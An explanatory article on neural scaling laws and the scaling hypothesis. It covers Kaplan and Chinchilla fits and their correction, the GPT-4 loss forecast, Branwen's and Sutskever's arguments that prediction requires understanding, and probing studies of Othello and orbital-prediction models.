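# The scaling hypothesis and scaling laws compared

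## What scaling laws measure and what the scaling hypothesis claims

In machine learning, a scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates a neural network's prediction error to the size of the network, the amount of training data and the amount of arithmetic the training takes. Researchers at Baidu, OpenAI and DeepMind worked out the best-known scaling laws between 2017 and 2022, and developers have since used them to plan large training runs. The scaling hypothesis is the claim that simple, general learning methods yield ever more intelligent behaviour as people scale them up. The idea is older than the laws, but its best-known statement dates from 2020, when the essayist Gwern Branwen set it out in response to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and cited OpenAI's scaling laws in support.

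Some authors also call scaling laws the "scaling hypothesis", but a person can accept every published scaling curve and still doubt that larger networks will learn to reason. How reasonable that doubt is depends on what the curves plot.

### Predicting the next token

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are the pieces, mostly words and parts of words, into which software first splits the text. The model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that turn its input into those probabilities, and N is the number of parameters. In pretraining, the first, general stage of training, a program runs the model over a large corpus, checks which token actually came next at each position, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. D is the number of tokens the model processes during pretraining.

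The loss measures how badly the model predicts. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.7 nats and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6 nats. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) Researchers average this over held-out text, which the model did not see in training, and call the average the cross-entropy loss. A model that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,257, the size OpenAI used in 2020, would have a loss of 10.8 nats. A loss of 2 nats is about what a model would get by choosing among seven equally likely tokens. No model can reach zero, because a sentence can often continue in several ways. The part of the loss caused by this unpredictability is called the irreducible loss.

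Compute, written C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For each token, every parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations for a model with N parameters. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4N. Training on D tokens therefore takes C ≈ 6ND operations. This rule of thumb comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), and it leaves out some smaller terms that matter mainly when the model processes very long passages at once.

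In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor multiplies another by a fixed factor. If loss falls as the 0.05 power of compute, then ten times the compute reduces the loss to 89 percent of its former value, and another tenfold increase reduces it to 89 percent of that. On logarithmic axes the points lie on a straight line whose slope is given by the exponent. The straight line can mislead, because each further reduction of 11 percent takes ten times as much compute as the one before. At an exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

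### How a scaling law is made

Researchers fix a network design, a body of data and a training recipe, then train a series of small models that differ in size or amount of training data. They fit a curve to the final losses and extend it to predict the loss of a far larger model. They do this mostly for financial reasons, since a laboratory can seldom afford to train its largest model twice and so has to choose the model's size (N) and the amount of training data (D) before it starts.

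Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese internet company Baidu published an early large survey of this kind, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), covering machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They shuffled each training set and cut it into portions that roughly doubled in size, spanning two to three orders of magnitude. For each portion they searched for the best-performing model size, and they scored every model on the same validation set. The work took about fifty years of processor time.

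In all four fields, the error fell as a power of the number of training examples. The exponents were about 0.066 for models that predict words, 0.094 for models that predict characters, 0.13 for translation, 0.30 for speech, and between 0.31 and 0.49 for images, depending on the measure of error. Earlier theory had mostly predicted 0.5 or 1. Doubling the data removes 29 percent of the error at an exponent of 0.5, but only about 4 percent at 0.066.

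Hestness and colleagues also found that a better network design or a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) moved the whole curve down without making it steeper. Two different designs for predicting words had nearly the same exponent, and switching optimisers on the character models lowered the error by about 5 percent throughout. On a curve this shallow, 5 percent is a useful gain. With an exponent of 0.094, achieving it through data alone would take about 1.7 times as much data. The results therefore favour size over ingenuity less clearly than people have assumed.

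These experiments related error to the amount of data. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) objected that such studies had shown that a power law exists but had not provided a way to predict a particular model's error. For language models, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI provided formulas in terms of parameters, data and compute. They worked mainly with Transformers, the network design that GPT-3 also uses, and trained them on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the data sets had between 22 million and 23 billion tokens.

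Loss fell as a power law, with exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for tokens and 0.050 for compute, as long as the other quantities were large enough not to limit performance. Doubling the parameters therefore reduced the loss by about 5 percent. At a given size, the shape of the network mattered little, and changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 could shift the loss by only a few percent. On other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, the loss was somewhat higher but fell in parallel.

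The curves had no visible bend, but Kaplan and colleagues knew that one had to come, because language has an irreducible loss above zero, while a pure power law falls toward zero. They found that, at large enough scale, their compute law predicted a lower loss than their data law allowed. They estimated that the two laws would cross at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute (8.6 × 10²³ operations) and a trillion parameters, with either figure uncertain by a factor of ten, and expected their laws to fail at or before that point. Within two years, DeepMind had trained its model Gopher with 5.76 × 10²³ operations, two thirds of the compute at the estimated crossing. Kaplan and colleagues also said they had no solid theoretical understanding of why any of them held, which made it hard to know when to trust the laws.

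### Chinchilla and the two shortfalls

Developers took the 2020 study as advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data. It found that the best model size grew as the 0.73 power of compute and the number of tokens as the 0.27 power, so the best use of ten times the compute was to train a model about five times larger on only about twice as much text. Laboratories accordingly built larger models but barely increased the training data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Gopher 280 billion, and both were trained on 300 billion tokens.

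Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reopened the question at DeepMind, with more than 400 models of 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the compute-optimal split, the one with the lowest loss for a given budget, by three methods. One method trained each model size for four different lengths of time and looked up which run was ahead at every level of compute. Another fixed nine budgets and varied the model size within each. The losses at each budget formed a valley, and its lowest point marked the best size. Both gave an exponent for parameters close to one half (0.50 and 0.49). For the remaining estimate, which gave 0.46, they fitted a single formula to all the final losses:

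L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have on this text. A/N^α is the loss added because the network is finite, and B/D^β is the loss added because it was trained on a finite amount of text. The compute-optimal model size then grows as C to the power β/(α+β), so if the two exponents are equal, parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Ten times the compute would then be best spent on a model 3.2 times larger, trained on 3.2 times more text.

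*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) lists the constants in the published paper's formula as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Gopher has 280 billion parameters (N), and N^0.34 is about 7,800, so the shortfall from size is 406.4/7,800, or 0.052 nats. It was trained on 300 billion tokens (D), and D^0.28 is about 1,635, so the shortfall from data is 410.7/1,635, or 0.251 nats. Adding the floor of 1.69 gives a predicted loss of 1.99 nats. By this formula, Gopher had about five times as much to gain from more data as from more parameters.

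Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute as Gopher. (The rule of thumb 6ND gives similar totals, 5.0 × 10²³ operations for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla.) Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters, so the formula's shortfall from size rises to 0.083 nats, but the shortfall from data drops to 0.163, and the total predicted loss is 1.94. The difference of about 0.06 nats means that Chinchilla should assign the right token about 6 percent more probability on average. Chinchilla beat Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of texts for testing language models. It also scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0 percent. The formula could not have predicted that gain because it contains only loss.

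Hoffmann and colleagues list as a limitation that they had only two runs to test their prediction at full scale. They also noticed that the trend bends slightly at high compute budgets, which would make the best models even smaller than their power law implies.

### What the replication corrected

The published formula contained an error. It implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, but Chinchilla was trained with 20, in line with the two methods that gave exponents near one half. Besiroglu and colleagues, at the research group Epoch AI, did not have DeepMind's data, so they reconstructed it from a published figure, reading model size and compute from each dot's position and loss from its colour. They then refitted the same formula to the 240 usable points they recovered.

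They traced the problem to two causes. The paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data shortfall by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. More seriously, the fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values, because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made the remaining improvements too small for it to continue. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explained why DeepMind's range for the model-size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was suspiciously narrow. Epoch estimated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

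The refitted constants (E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348, β = 0.366) change the worked example.

| Model and constants | Floor E | Shortfall from size | Shortfall from data | Loss, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, as published | 1.690 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla, as published | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Gopher, refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
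| Chinchilla, refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The refit barely changes the totals, but it makes Chinchilla's two shortfalls nearly equal, as they should be when the budget is split well and the exponents are nearly equal. The formula now also agrees with the 20 tokens per parameter that DeepMind used. Chinchilla was a quarter of a nat above the floor according to the published constants, but only 0.16 according to the refit. Two sets of constants can therefore agree on every model trained so far and still differ by a third on how much further the loss can fall.

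*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) supports the correction. It recovered the data from the same paper's figures by a more exact method and found an exponent of about 0.50, which is consistent with an equal split. Its uncertainty range was more than forty times as wide as the one DeepMind had reported, so the estimate is much less precise than the original paper claimed.

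### Why the advice changed and the curve did not

OpenAI and DeepMind had studied the same kind of network on the same kind of task but gave developers quite different advice. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the adjustments to the parameters shrink during training. A model halfway through a long schedule has not yet had its final, fine adjustments, so its loss is higher than it would be under a short schedule. They argued that OpenAI had used one fixed schedule and therefore underestimated how well short runs could perform. DeepMind's runs were also larger. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a related explanation, that OpenAI extrapolated from models early in training.

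*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes most of the discrepancy to how OpenAI counted parameters. A language model contains a table, the embedding, with a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. OpenAI left this table out of its parameter count, N, because the trend looked cleaner without it. The omission hardly matters in a large model, but the table can make up most of a small one. Pearce and Song estimate that it holds half of all parameters when the rest come to about ten million, and OpenAI's series started far below that. As models grow out of this range, the number of parameters OpenAI counted grows faster than the total, so the best model size appears to rise more steeply with compute than it does.

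To check this, Pearce and Song took DeepMind's formula, recounted the parameters in OpenAI's way and simulated training runs over OpenAI's range of sizes. The exponent came out between 0.74 and 0.78, compared with OpenAI's 0.73. They also trained five very small models and got 0.49 when they counted the embedding parameters and 0.74 when they didn't. Switching from OpenAI's kind of schedule to DeepMind's only raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, a small change in the opposite direction from the one DeepMind's explanation implies. The case is fairly convincing because the trained models agree with the simulation, though five models of under five million parameters would be weak evidence by themselves.

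The power-law form held despite all this because loss is not very sensitive to how compute is split between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues had found that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most about 20 percent more compute to reach the same loss. A laboratory can therefore divide its compute somewhat badly for years and still see its models' loss fall along a fairly smooth curve.

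Most of the apparent change in the compute exponent, from about 0.05 to between 0.15 and 0.18, comes from whether researchers fit the total loss, L, or the reducible loss, L − E. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the literature and finds values near 0.05 in almost every case where researchers fit a pure power law to the total loss. The larger values come from fits to the reducible loss. The total loss falls more slowly in proportional terms because it includes the constant E. If E is 1.82 and the total loss is 2.6 nats, a reducible loss that falls as the 0.178 power of compute makes the total fall as roughly the 0.05 power.

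The choice between a pure power law and a formula with a floor makes a real difference close to the floor. From Chinchilla's position, a pure power law with exponent 0.05 predicts that ten times the compute will lower the loss by 11 percent, while the refitted formula with its floor predicts a little under 3 percent. Which prediction is right matters to anyone paying for the compute, whether or not they think either number measures intelligence.

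### What a fit holds fixed

A scaling law predicts how the loss will change with scale if everything else, including the training text and the way it is split into tokens, stays the same. Kaplan and colleagues warn that the constants in front of their power laws depend on the vocabulary and have no fundamental meaning. For the same reason, losses in nats per token from different laboratories cannot be compared directly. Some features carry over better. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated one of their methods on a different web corpus and on computer code, and again found that parameters and tokens should grow together. But Besiroglu and colleagues mention later work in which better data lowered the optimal number of tokens per parameter.

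The network design and training recipe stay fixed too, so a new design or recipe can put a laboratory's models on a different curve. Most of these fits assume that the model sees each piece of text at most once.

A scaling law's predictions also depend on the ratio of tokens to parameters in the small runs used to fit it. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted the formulas to runs that all had the same ratio, then tried to predict runs with other ratios. DeepMind's formula explained 78 percent of the variation and OpenAI's 50 percent. This is a problem in current practice because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* points out, 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. A company that will run a model for millions of users may prefer to train a smaller one far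 past that ratio, since each answer then costs less.

The formula itself is also unsettled. *Skaling* (2026) uses DeepMind's exponents with OpenAI's way of combining model size and data. On one large collection of runs, this raises the share of variation explained from 99.5 to 99.8 percent, which suggests that the old form was a good approximation but not exact.

### The GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI gave a strong demonstration of scaling laws when it predicted GPT-4's final loss. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company fitted a power law with an irreducible-loss term, L(C) = aC^b + c, to the final losses of much smaller models trained by the same methods. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run, and the fitted curve predicted the final loss "with high accuracy". OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code,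 which was not in the training set, so memorisation should not have improved the result.

The extrapolation to GPT-4 was long, but it is not quite clear how much smaller the small models were. The GPT-4 report says they used "at most 10,000x less compute", which can mean that either the largest or the smallest of them used a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* takes it to mean the largest.

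The forecast is impressive because it required so few assumptions. It didn't depend on whether GPT-4 would understand code, what else the model would be able to do, or why loss falls as a power of compute. An engineer who dismissed the whole enterprise could have made the same, equally accurate forecast. The report gives a practical reason for making one, which is that a run of that size is too expensive to tune by trial and error, so the company needed small runs to stand in for the large one.

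This result calls for some caution because OpenAI checked its own forecast and published neither the model's size nor the compute used, so outsiders could not repeat the test. A company also has more reason to publish a forecast that came true than one that did not. The regularity was partly OpenAI's own doing, since it had spent much of the project building training software that behaves similarly at every scale. In the same report, OpenAI also forecast pass rates on part of a coding test, with more conditions attached, and conceded that some capabilities remain hard to predict.

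### The hypothesis in Branwen's words

Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) starts from GPT-3's ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Loss curves did not show this ability, nobody had built GPT-3 to have it, and the model's design was much the same as that of its predecessor, GPT-2. Branwen took this as one case of a general pattern he called the blessings of scale, in which faults of small networks that researchers had tried to fix with clever designs went away when the networks became large and their data varied. From this pattern he theorized that intelligence is "'just' simple neural units & learning algorithms applied to diverse experiences", at a scale that was out of reach when he wrote.

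Branwen's strong version adds the condition that somebody must first have found an architecture that scales, one that, like the brain, processes different kinds of data in much the same way. He names self-attention, the core of the Transformer, as an example. After that, people need only train larger networks, and cleverer behaviour will appear without anyone designing it, because it is "the easiest way to optimize" across everything the network has to learn. A small network with little data does best by memorising and using shallow cues. As the data grows in quantity and variety, he argues, memorising takes more of the network's capacity than working things out, so training favours the part of the network that works things out. For text, he relies on what he calls the pretraining thesis, that predicting text well enough requires understanding what it is about.

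Branwen used a formula like OpenAI's, which sets no minimum loss, to estimate that a successor with a thousand times GPT-3's compute might reduce the loss from about 1.73 to 1.24. DeepMind's later fits put the minimum loss well above 1.24. The two laboratories' texts and tokens differ too much for a strict comparison, but a formula with no minimum will eventually predict too low a loss. The revision did not obviously weaken his hypothesis, which doesn't depend on a particular exponent or on how to divide a compute budget. The hypothesis also gives no numerical predictions. Branwen writes in the essay that he knows of nobody who had predicted quantitatively that such abilities would appear at the scale where they did, and that he does not know what a larger model would learn.

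Branwen presents the idea as an old one that a few early neural network researchers held against the general opinion. He takes the timing from Hans Moravec, a pioneer of robotics. By Branwen's account, Moravec projected the growth of computing power decades ahead and concluded that prototypes at the level of a tiny insect would become affordable in the 2010s, and the first systems somewhat below human level in the 2020s. Such a forecast depends on the assumption that hardware is the bottleneck, and it leaves open what program the hardware should run.

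The computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" is about which kinds of AI research succeed. As Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) summarise it in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Sutton looked back over seventy years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Methods built on people's own knowledge of the problem did well for a while, and then general methods of search and learning overtook them as computers got cheaper. One can accept this lesson and still expect the winning general method to be one nobody has invented yet. Branwen made the bolder claim that the methods of 2020 were already mostly good enough, though inefficient.

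### Two meanings of "weak"

The literature also has a "weak" scaling hypothesis, or rather two of them, with little in common.

Branwen uses "weak scaling hypothesis" for the view he attributed to DeepMind in 2020. On this view, general intelligence will need the right algorithms for abilities such as memory, exploration and planning. Researchers must invent these one at a time, as if copying a mammal's brain module by module, and each module will then improve with scale. The weak hypothesis conflicts with his strong one because it denies that a single uniform network would develop these modules on its own. This is Branwen's interpretation, as an outsider, of DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI. The weak hypothesis does not contradict scaling laws, and DeepMind published the Chinchilla study two years later.

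The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin use "weak" for a different claim, that test loss falls as a power of compute. Their strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls. Their weak claim is simply a scaling law, and the strong hypothesis builds on it rather than competing with it. Someone who believes that every mental faculty needs its own invention could still accept the weak claim.

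Their strong version also differs from Branwen's because it includes surprise in the definition, and surprise is then their main objection to it. Branwen treated the surprise as a fact about the forecasters of his day. If someone learned to predict exactly when each ability arrives, that would not weaken his hypothesis, but their version would no longer describe what happens.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin make a mistake about the power law that affects what would count as a refutation. They quote exponents from 0.07 to 0.35 as the rate at which loss falls with compute, but the range comes from Hestness and colleagues, who measured error against the number of training examples. Their test for falsifying the weak hypothesis then requires an exponent between 0.1 and 0.35, which OpenAI's exponent of 0.050 for compute had already failed to meet in 2020. A fairer test is whether a larger run, trained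 by the same recipe, falls on the curve fitted to the smaller runs, whatever the exponent.

It saves confusion to call the power law a scaling law and to keep "scaling hypothesis" for Branwen's strong version.

| | Scaling law | Scaling hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of claim | A fitted regularity, with constants that hold for one kind of data, network and training recipe | An explanation of where intelligence comes from, and a broad forecast based on it |
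| What it is about | Average loss on held-out data as parameters, data or compute grow | What large networks become able to do, and why training leads them there |
| What would refute it | A well-run larger training run, on the same recipe, whose loss misses the extrapolated curve | Networks that keep growing on varied data and keep lowering their loss, yet stop gaining in general ability; or abilities that arrive only when people design a separate module for each |

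## The view that good prediction requires understanding

A scaling law doesn't explain why a network with a lower loss should also be more intelligent. The scaling hypothesis needs an explanation, and Branwen's is the pretraining thesis, which holds that good enough prediction requires understanding. *The Scaling Hypothesis* starts from the premise that what people write depends on their reasoning and on their knowledge of the world, such as that causes come before effects and that objects persist when nobody is looking. Once a model has learned the easy statistical patterns, Branwen argues, it can improve further only where the next word depends on this kind of knowledge.

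### From letter frequencies to reasoning

Branwen describes a single training run and gives the loss in bits per character. His illustrative figures come from watching small networks that predict text one character at a time. An untrained model starts at 8 bits, the same number an ordinary file uses per character. Learning how often each letter and the space occur brings the loss down to around 5 bits. This happens very fast because every character in the corpus gives evidence of these frequencies. Words take longer, since there are many thousands of them and any one may be missing from a dozen samples. By the time the model has learned spelling, plurals and punctuation, the loss is at 3 to 4 bits, and the model's output is spelled correctly but makes no sense.

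The model then has little left to gain within words, and its next improvements come from associations between them. Nautical terms appear together in sea stories. After "Jefferson", the name "Washington" becomes more likely, so the model should put some probability on a W and, if the W comes, nearly all its probability on the remaining letters. Such associations bring the loss a little under 3 bits. Then words like "President" and "after" also begin to help, and at about 2 bits the model writes meaningful sentences, such as "Jefferson was President after Washington", though it sometimes gets the order wrong. Older programs that predict from counts of short word sequences fall behind at about this point. They can store ever longer pieces of the corpus, but they cannot keep track of which brackets and quotation marks are still open.

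As its loss falls from 2 bits to 1, the model learns to keep pronouns consistent and imitate genres, and its output sounds human for a few sentences. The remaining errors span longer passages, as when somebody who was alive is dead ten sentences later or an essay drifts away from its conclusion. Branwen puts human performance at about 0.7 bits, which leaves a gap of more than 0.4 bits. He thinks that gap contains everything the model still fails to understand, such as what a freezer does to ice cream or what a dozen scheming dinner guests believe about one another.

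The human figure is uncertain. Claude Shannon estimated it in 1951 by having people guess the next character of a text, and a passage that Branwen quotes gives his estimate as 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. That range is wider than the gap in question, so the story is better evidence about the order in which a model learns things than about how much it still has to improve.

### The last bits

Branwen concludes that the last bits are the deepest, because they require the most of what people call intelligence. His example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream." A model that has learned nothing about gender and guesses between "he" and "she" at random loses one bit more on that word than a model that predicts "she" with certainty. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, the difference is 0.014 bits per character, in line with Branwen's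 figure of under 0.02. The average difference is smaller in ordinary text, where most sentences contain no such choice. For mistakes such as treating a living character as dead, he puts it below a ten-thousandth of a bit.

Differences roughly this small do separate large models. At about four characters per token, the formulas in the previous section give Chinchilla a loss 0.01 to 0.02 bits per character lower than Gopher's, depending on whose constants one uses. Branwen compares the last bits to the rare choices in a person's life. A single such choice can put someone in prison, and people differ in these few choices, while nearly everyone is equally good at everyday actions such as picking up a mug or climbing stairs.

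Some of the remaining loss comes from missing facts rather than a lack of understanding. A model can lower its loss by a hundredth of a bit by learning more surnames, dates and telephone numbers. Branwen makes a similar point in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (Branwen, 2022). He says that a GPT model will memorise a huge number of facts before learning to reason becomes worthwhile, because facts lower the loss a lot and reasoning helps with the next token only occasionally. If understanding is worth as few bits as the pronoun example suggests, a small drop in loss can hide a large gain in understanding, but training also favours that gain only weakly.

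### Why memorising should lose in the end

Drawing on several lines of research, Branwen tentatively suggests how training could take a network beyond memorising facts. In his account, a large network contains a vast number of sub-models, each a partial solution that uses some of the network's parameters. Many fit accidents of the training data, but their errors differ and average out, which biases the network towards simple solutions. Sub-models that memorise or rely on superficial cues come first because they are the quickest to learn and the easiest to represent. If the data isn't varied enough to make them fail, the network learns nothing deeper. Branwen calls neural networks "lazy" for this reason. A network trained only on pictures of dogs and cats can learn a separate detector for each without learning anything about four-legged mammals in general, and neither detector will help much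 with recognising ferrets.

Branwen uses arithmetic to illustrate how a network could move beyond memorisation. The space a network needs to encode the procedure for addition could probably hold tens of thousands of worked sums instead, enough to cover all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100. But there are 10 billion pairs of numbers below 100,000, and a corpus the size of GPT-3's contains sums of every length, many of them only implied by the text. A sub-model that memorises sums has to keep growing, while one that adds can stay the same size. Branwen argues that after enough examples, the simplest sub-model that predicts the sums is one that actually does addition, and the network may switch to it quite suddenly. He explains GPT-3's ability to pick up tasks from a prompt in the same way. The corpus contains so many slightly different tasks that learning how to learn a task becomes more efficient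 than learning each one separately.

Some of the evidence he cites concerns variety directly. In video games with program-generated levels, agents trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels one by one and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen. The mechanism predicts this pattern, but a game level is much simpler than a page of text, and the result doesn't show how much variety a harder skill would need.

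### Prediction as compression

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023 that a model can predict tokens well only if it understands "the underlying reality" that produced them. He argued that people with thoughts, feelings and ideas wrote the tokens, so a good enough predictor has to work out what those thoughts, feelings and ideas are. He also concluded that such a model could surpass the people it learned from, because someone could ask it what an imaginary person of exceptional insight would do. When Patel asked where that insight would come from, Sutskever said the model could extrapolate from the data of ordinary people, though he claimed only that this should work "to a pretty decent degree". Held-out loss can't test this extrapolation, because nobody has written the text that the imaginary person would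 write.

Sutskever gave a more formal version in a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley the same year, which *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"* transcribes. He began by asking why reducing a model's prediction error on raw text should improve anything else, such as the quality of its translations. When people label every training example with the right answer, a short proof guarantees that a model with fewer degrees of freedom than examples, and few errors on them, will also make few errors on new examples from the same source. In pretraining, the developer minimises one quantity in the hope of improving another, and has no such guarantee.

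His answer relies on the fact that every predictor is also a compressor. If a model gives probability p to the token that comes next, an encoder can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, so the compressed file's size is the sum of the model's losses. A model with a loss of 1 bit per character could shrink a text stored at 8 bits per character to an eighth of its size, not counting the model itself, which the recipient needs to unpack the file.

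Now take two files, X and Y, and a very good compressor C. Write |C(X)| for the compressed size of X, and XY for the two files joined together. A good compressor will use patterns it finds in X to save space on Y, so

|C(XY)| ≤ |C(X)| + |C(Y)|

The space saved comes from the structure that the two files share. If X is a huge collection of text and Y is the task the developer cares about, a better compressor will find more in X that is useful for Y.

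The best possible compressor would replace a file with the shortest computer program that outputs it. The length of that program is the file's Kolmogorov complexity, K(X). For any other compressor C,

K(X) ≤ |C(X)| + (the length of C's own code) + a constant

because one way to write a program that outputs X is to include the compressed file along with the code that unpacks it. So no compressor can beat the ideal one by more than the length of its own code. Nobody can run the ideal compressor, since it would have to search through all possible programs, but Sutskever argued that training a network does something similar on a small scale. A neural network is a little computer, its parameters are the program, and the training procedure searches for parameters that compress the data well.

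The inequalities hold for the ideal compressor, and Sutskever applies them to real networks by analogy. *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?* reports a limit that somebody raised during the talk: the order of the data doesn't affect Kolmogorov complexity, but it does affect a network in training. Sutskever said that even the ideal compressor, which makes the best possible use of X, gains nothing if X is random noise, and that a developer doesn't know in advance whether the unlabelled data will help.

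### The argument as three premises

Branwen's and Sutskever's versions depend on the same premises:

1. A model that predicted text perfectly would have to understand what the text is about.
2. Training at a scale people can afford brings models towards that point.
3. Shallow solutions stop paying before the data or the money runs out, so further progress has to come from deeper ones.

The premise that perfect prediction requires understanding is almost a logical truth if understanding something means being able to respond correctly whatever comes up. Text includes exam papers, proofs and arguments between experts, and anyone who could continue all of them correctly could do the work they require. The exception is a lookup table of every text and its continuation, which would predict perfectly without understanding anything. No such table could exist, because if each token has about seven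 likely successors, there are about 10⁸⁴ plausible passages of only a hundred tokens, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The premise is less secure for a model that predicts as well as people only on average. Such a model could know far more facts than any person but reason worse, and still have the same loss. Branwen avoids this problem by supposing that the model does as well as a person "for every string", a much stronger condition than matching the human figure of 0.7 bits.

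Branwen calls the pretraining thesis "logically impeccable" but says he never found it convincing, because it feels like a magic trick. He compares it to AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent that considers every program which could have produced its observations. Methods like this "solve" intelligence on paper but would need computers bigger than the universe, and prediction might have the same problem. Learning to reason might take more text than exists, an impossible amount of compute, or a different architecture, and a model might keep absorbing facts forever without ever learning to reason. This doubt applies especially to Sutskever's argument, because his ideal compressor belongs to the same family as AIXI.

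These doubts are about what happens in practice, so a definition of understanding can't settle them. Branwen gave them up because GPT-3 convinced him that the method had needed only more compute and data than anyone had been willing to risk. Scaling laws support the premise that training brings models closer to perfect prediction, but leave uncertain how far models still have to go. Branwen roughly extrapolated that human-level prediction would take about two million times GPT-3's compute. Scaling laws don't directly show whether shallow solutions eventually stop improving prediction, because a loss curve looks the same whether a model improved by reasoning or by memorizing. To find out, researchers have to look inside networks or give them tasks on which shallow and deep solutions produce different answers.

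### A board inside a network

Games are useful for testing this view because researchers know exactly what there is to understand. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a GPT-2-style network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, in which placing a piece can flip others across the board. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the network was never given the board or the rules, yet it reliably produced legal moves. Li and colleagues found evidence that it had an internal representation of the current position, which they called an emergent world model.

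*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) defines a world model as a mapping of a world, ideally one that preserves its structure. It describes two collections of games, 132,588 from championships and about 23.8 million synthetic ones, and takes the Othello results as support for the idea that language models can learn the rules of a system instead of memorising patterns. This is close to what Branwen's mechanism predicts, since tracking the board is a compact way to find the legal moves and there are too many possible games to store.

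Researchers usually look for such a representation with a probe, a small extra model that they train to read the board from the network's internal activity. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) object in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that a probe may be able to recover several different descriptions of the game from that activity without revealing which of them the network uses.

They therefore tested a trained network on a new task. They assigned each Othello position a 0 or a 1 at random, trained the network further on 100 examples, and had it predict the values of other positions. They repeated this with 100 such sets. If the network had learned to represent board positions, it should give the same answer for two move sequences that lead to the same position, and often different answers for different positions. They scored both tendencies on a scale where 1 is perfect. The Transformer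 scored 0.70 for treating identical positions alike, no better than the same network without Othello training (0.71). Its score for distinguishing different positions was 0.62, down from 0.84 without the training. Yet the trained networks' top prediction was a legal move about nine times in ten.

A further experiment by Vafa and colleagues suggests why. They took a network that had learned Othello and trained it to output the whole board. It often got some squares wrong, but the board it produced frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The networks also tended to confuse different positions that allow the same moves. They had learned only as much about the board as they needed to find a legal move, which was all that predicting the next move required.

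### Kepler without Newton

Vafa and colleagues' best-known experiment tested whether a network that learns to predict planets' positions, as Johannes Kepler did, also learns Isaac Newton's law of gravitation. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton's law, which came later, explains the ellipses and much else. The team simulated ten million solar systems and trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position, even in solar systems it had not seen.

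The researchers then trained the network to predict forces. They gave it the true force at 1 percent of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. A simple method with access to the true positions, velocities and masses did well on the same task. They also trained the network to predict the strength of the force across 10,000 solar systems, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its predictions followed. Five samples of solar systems produced five different laws, none of them Newton's. Three didn't include distance, and one made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass.

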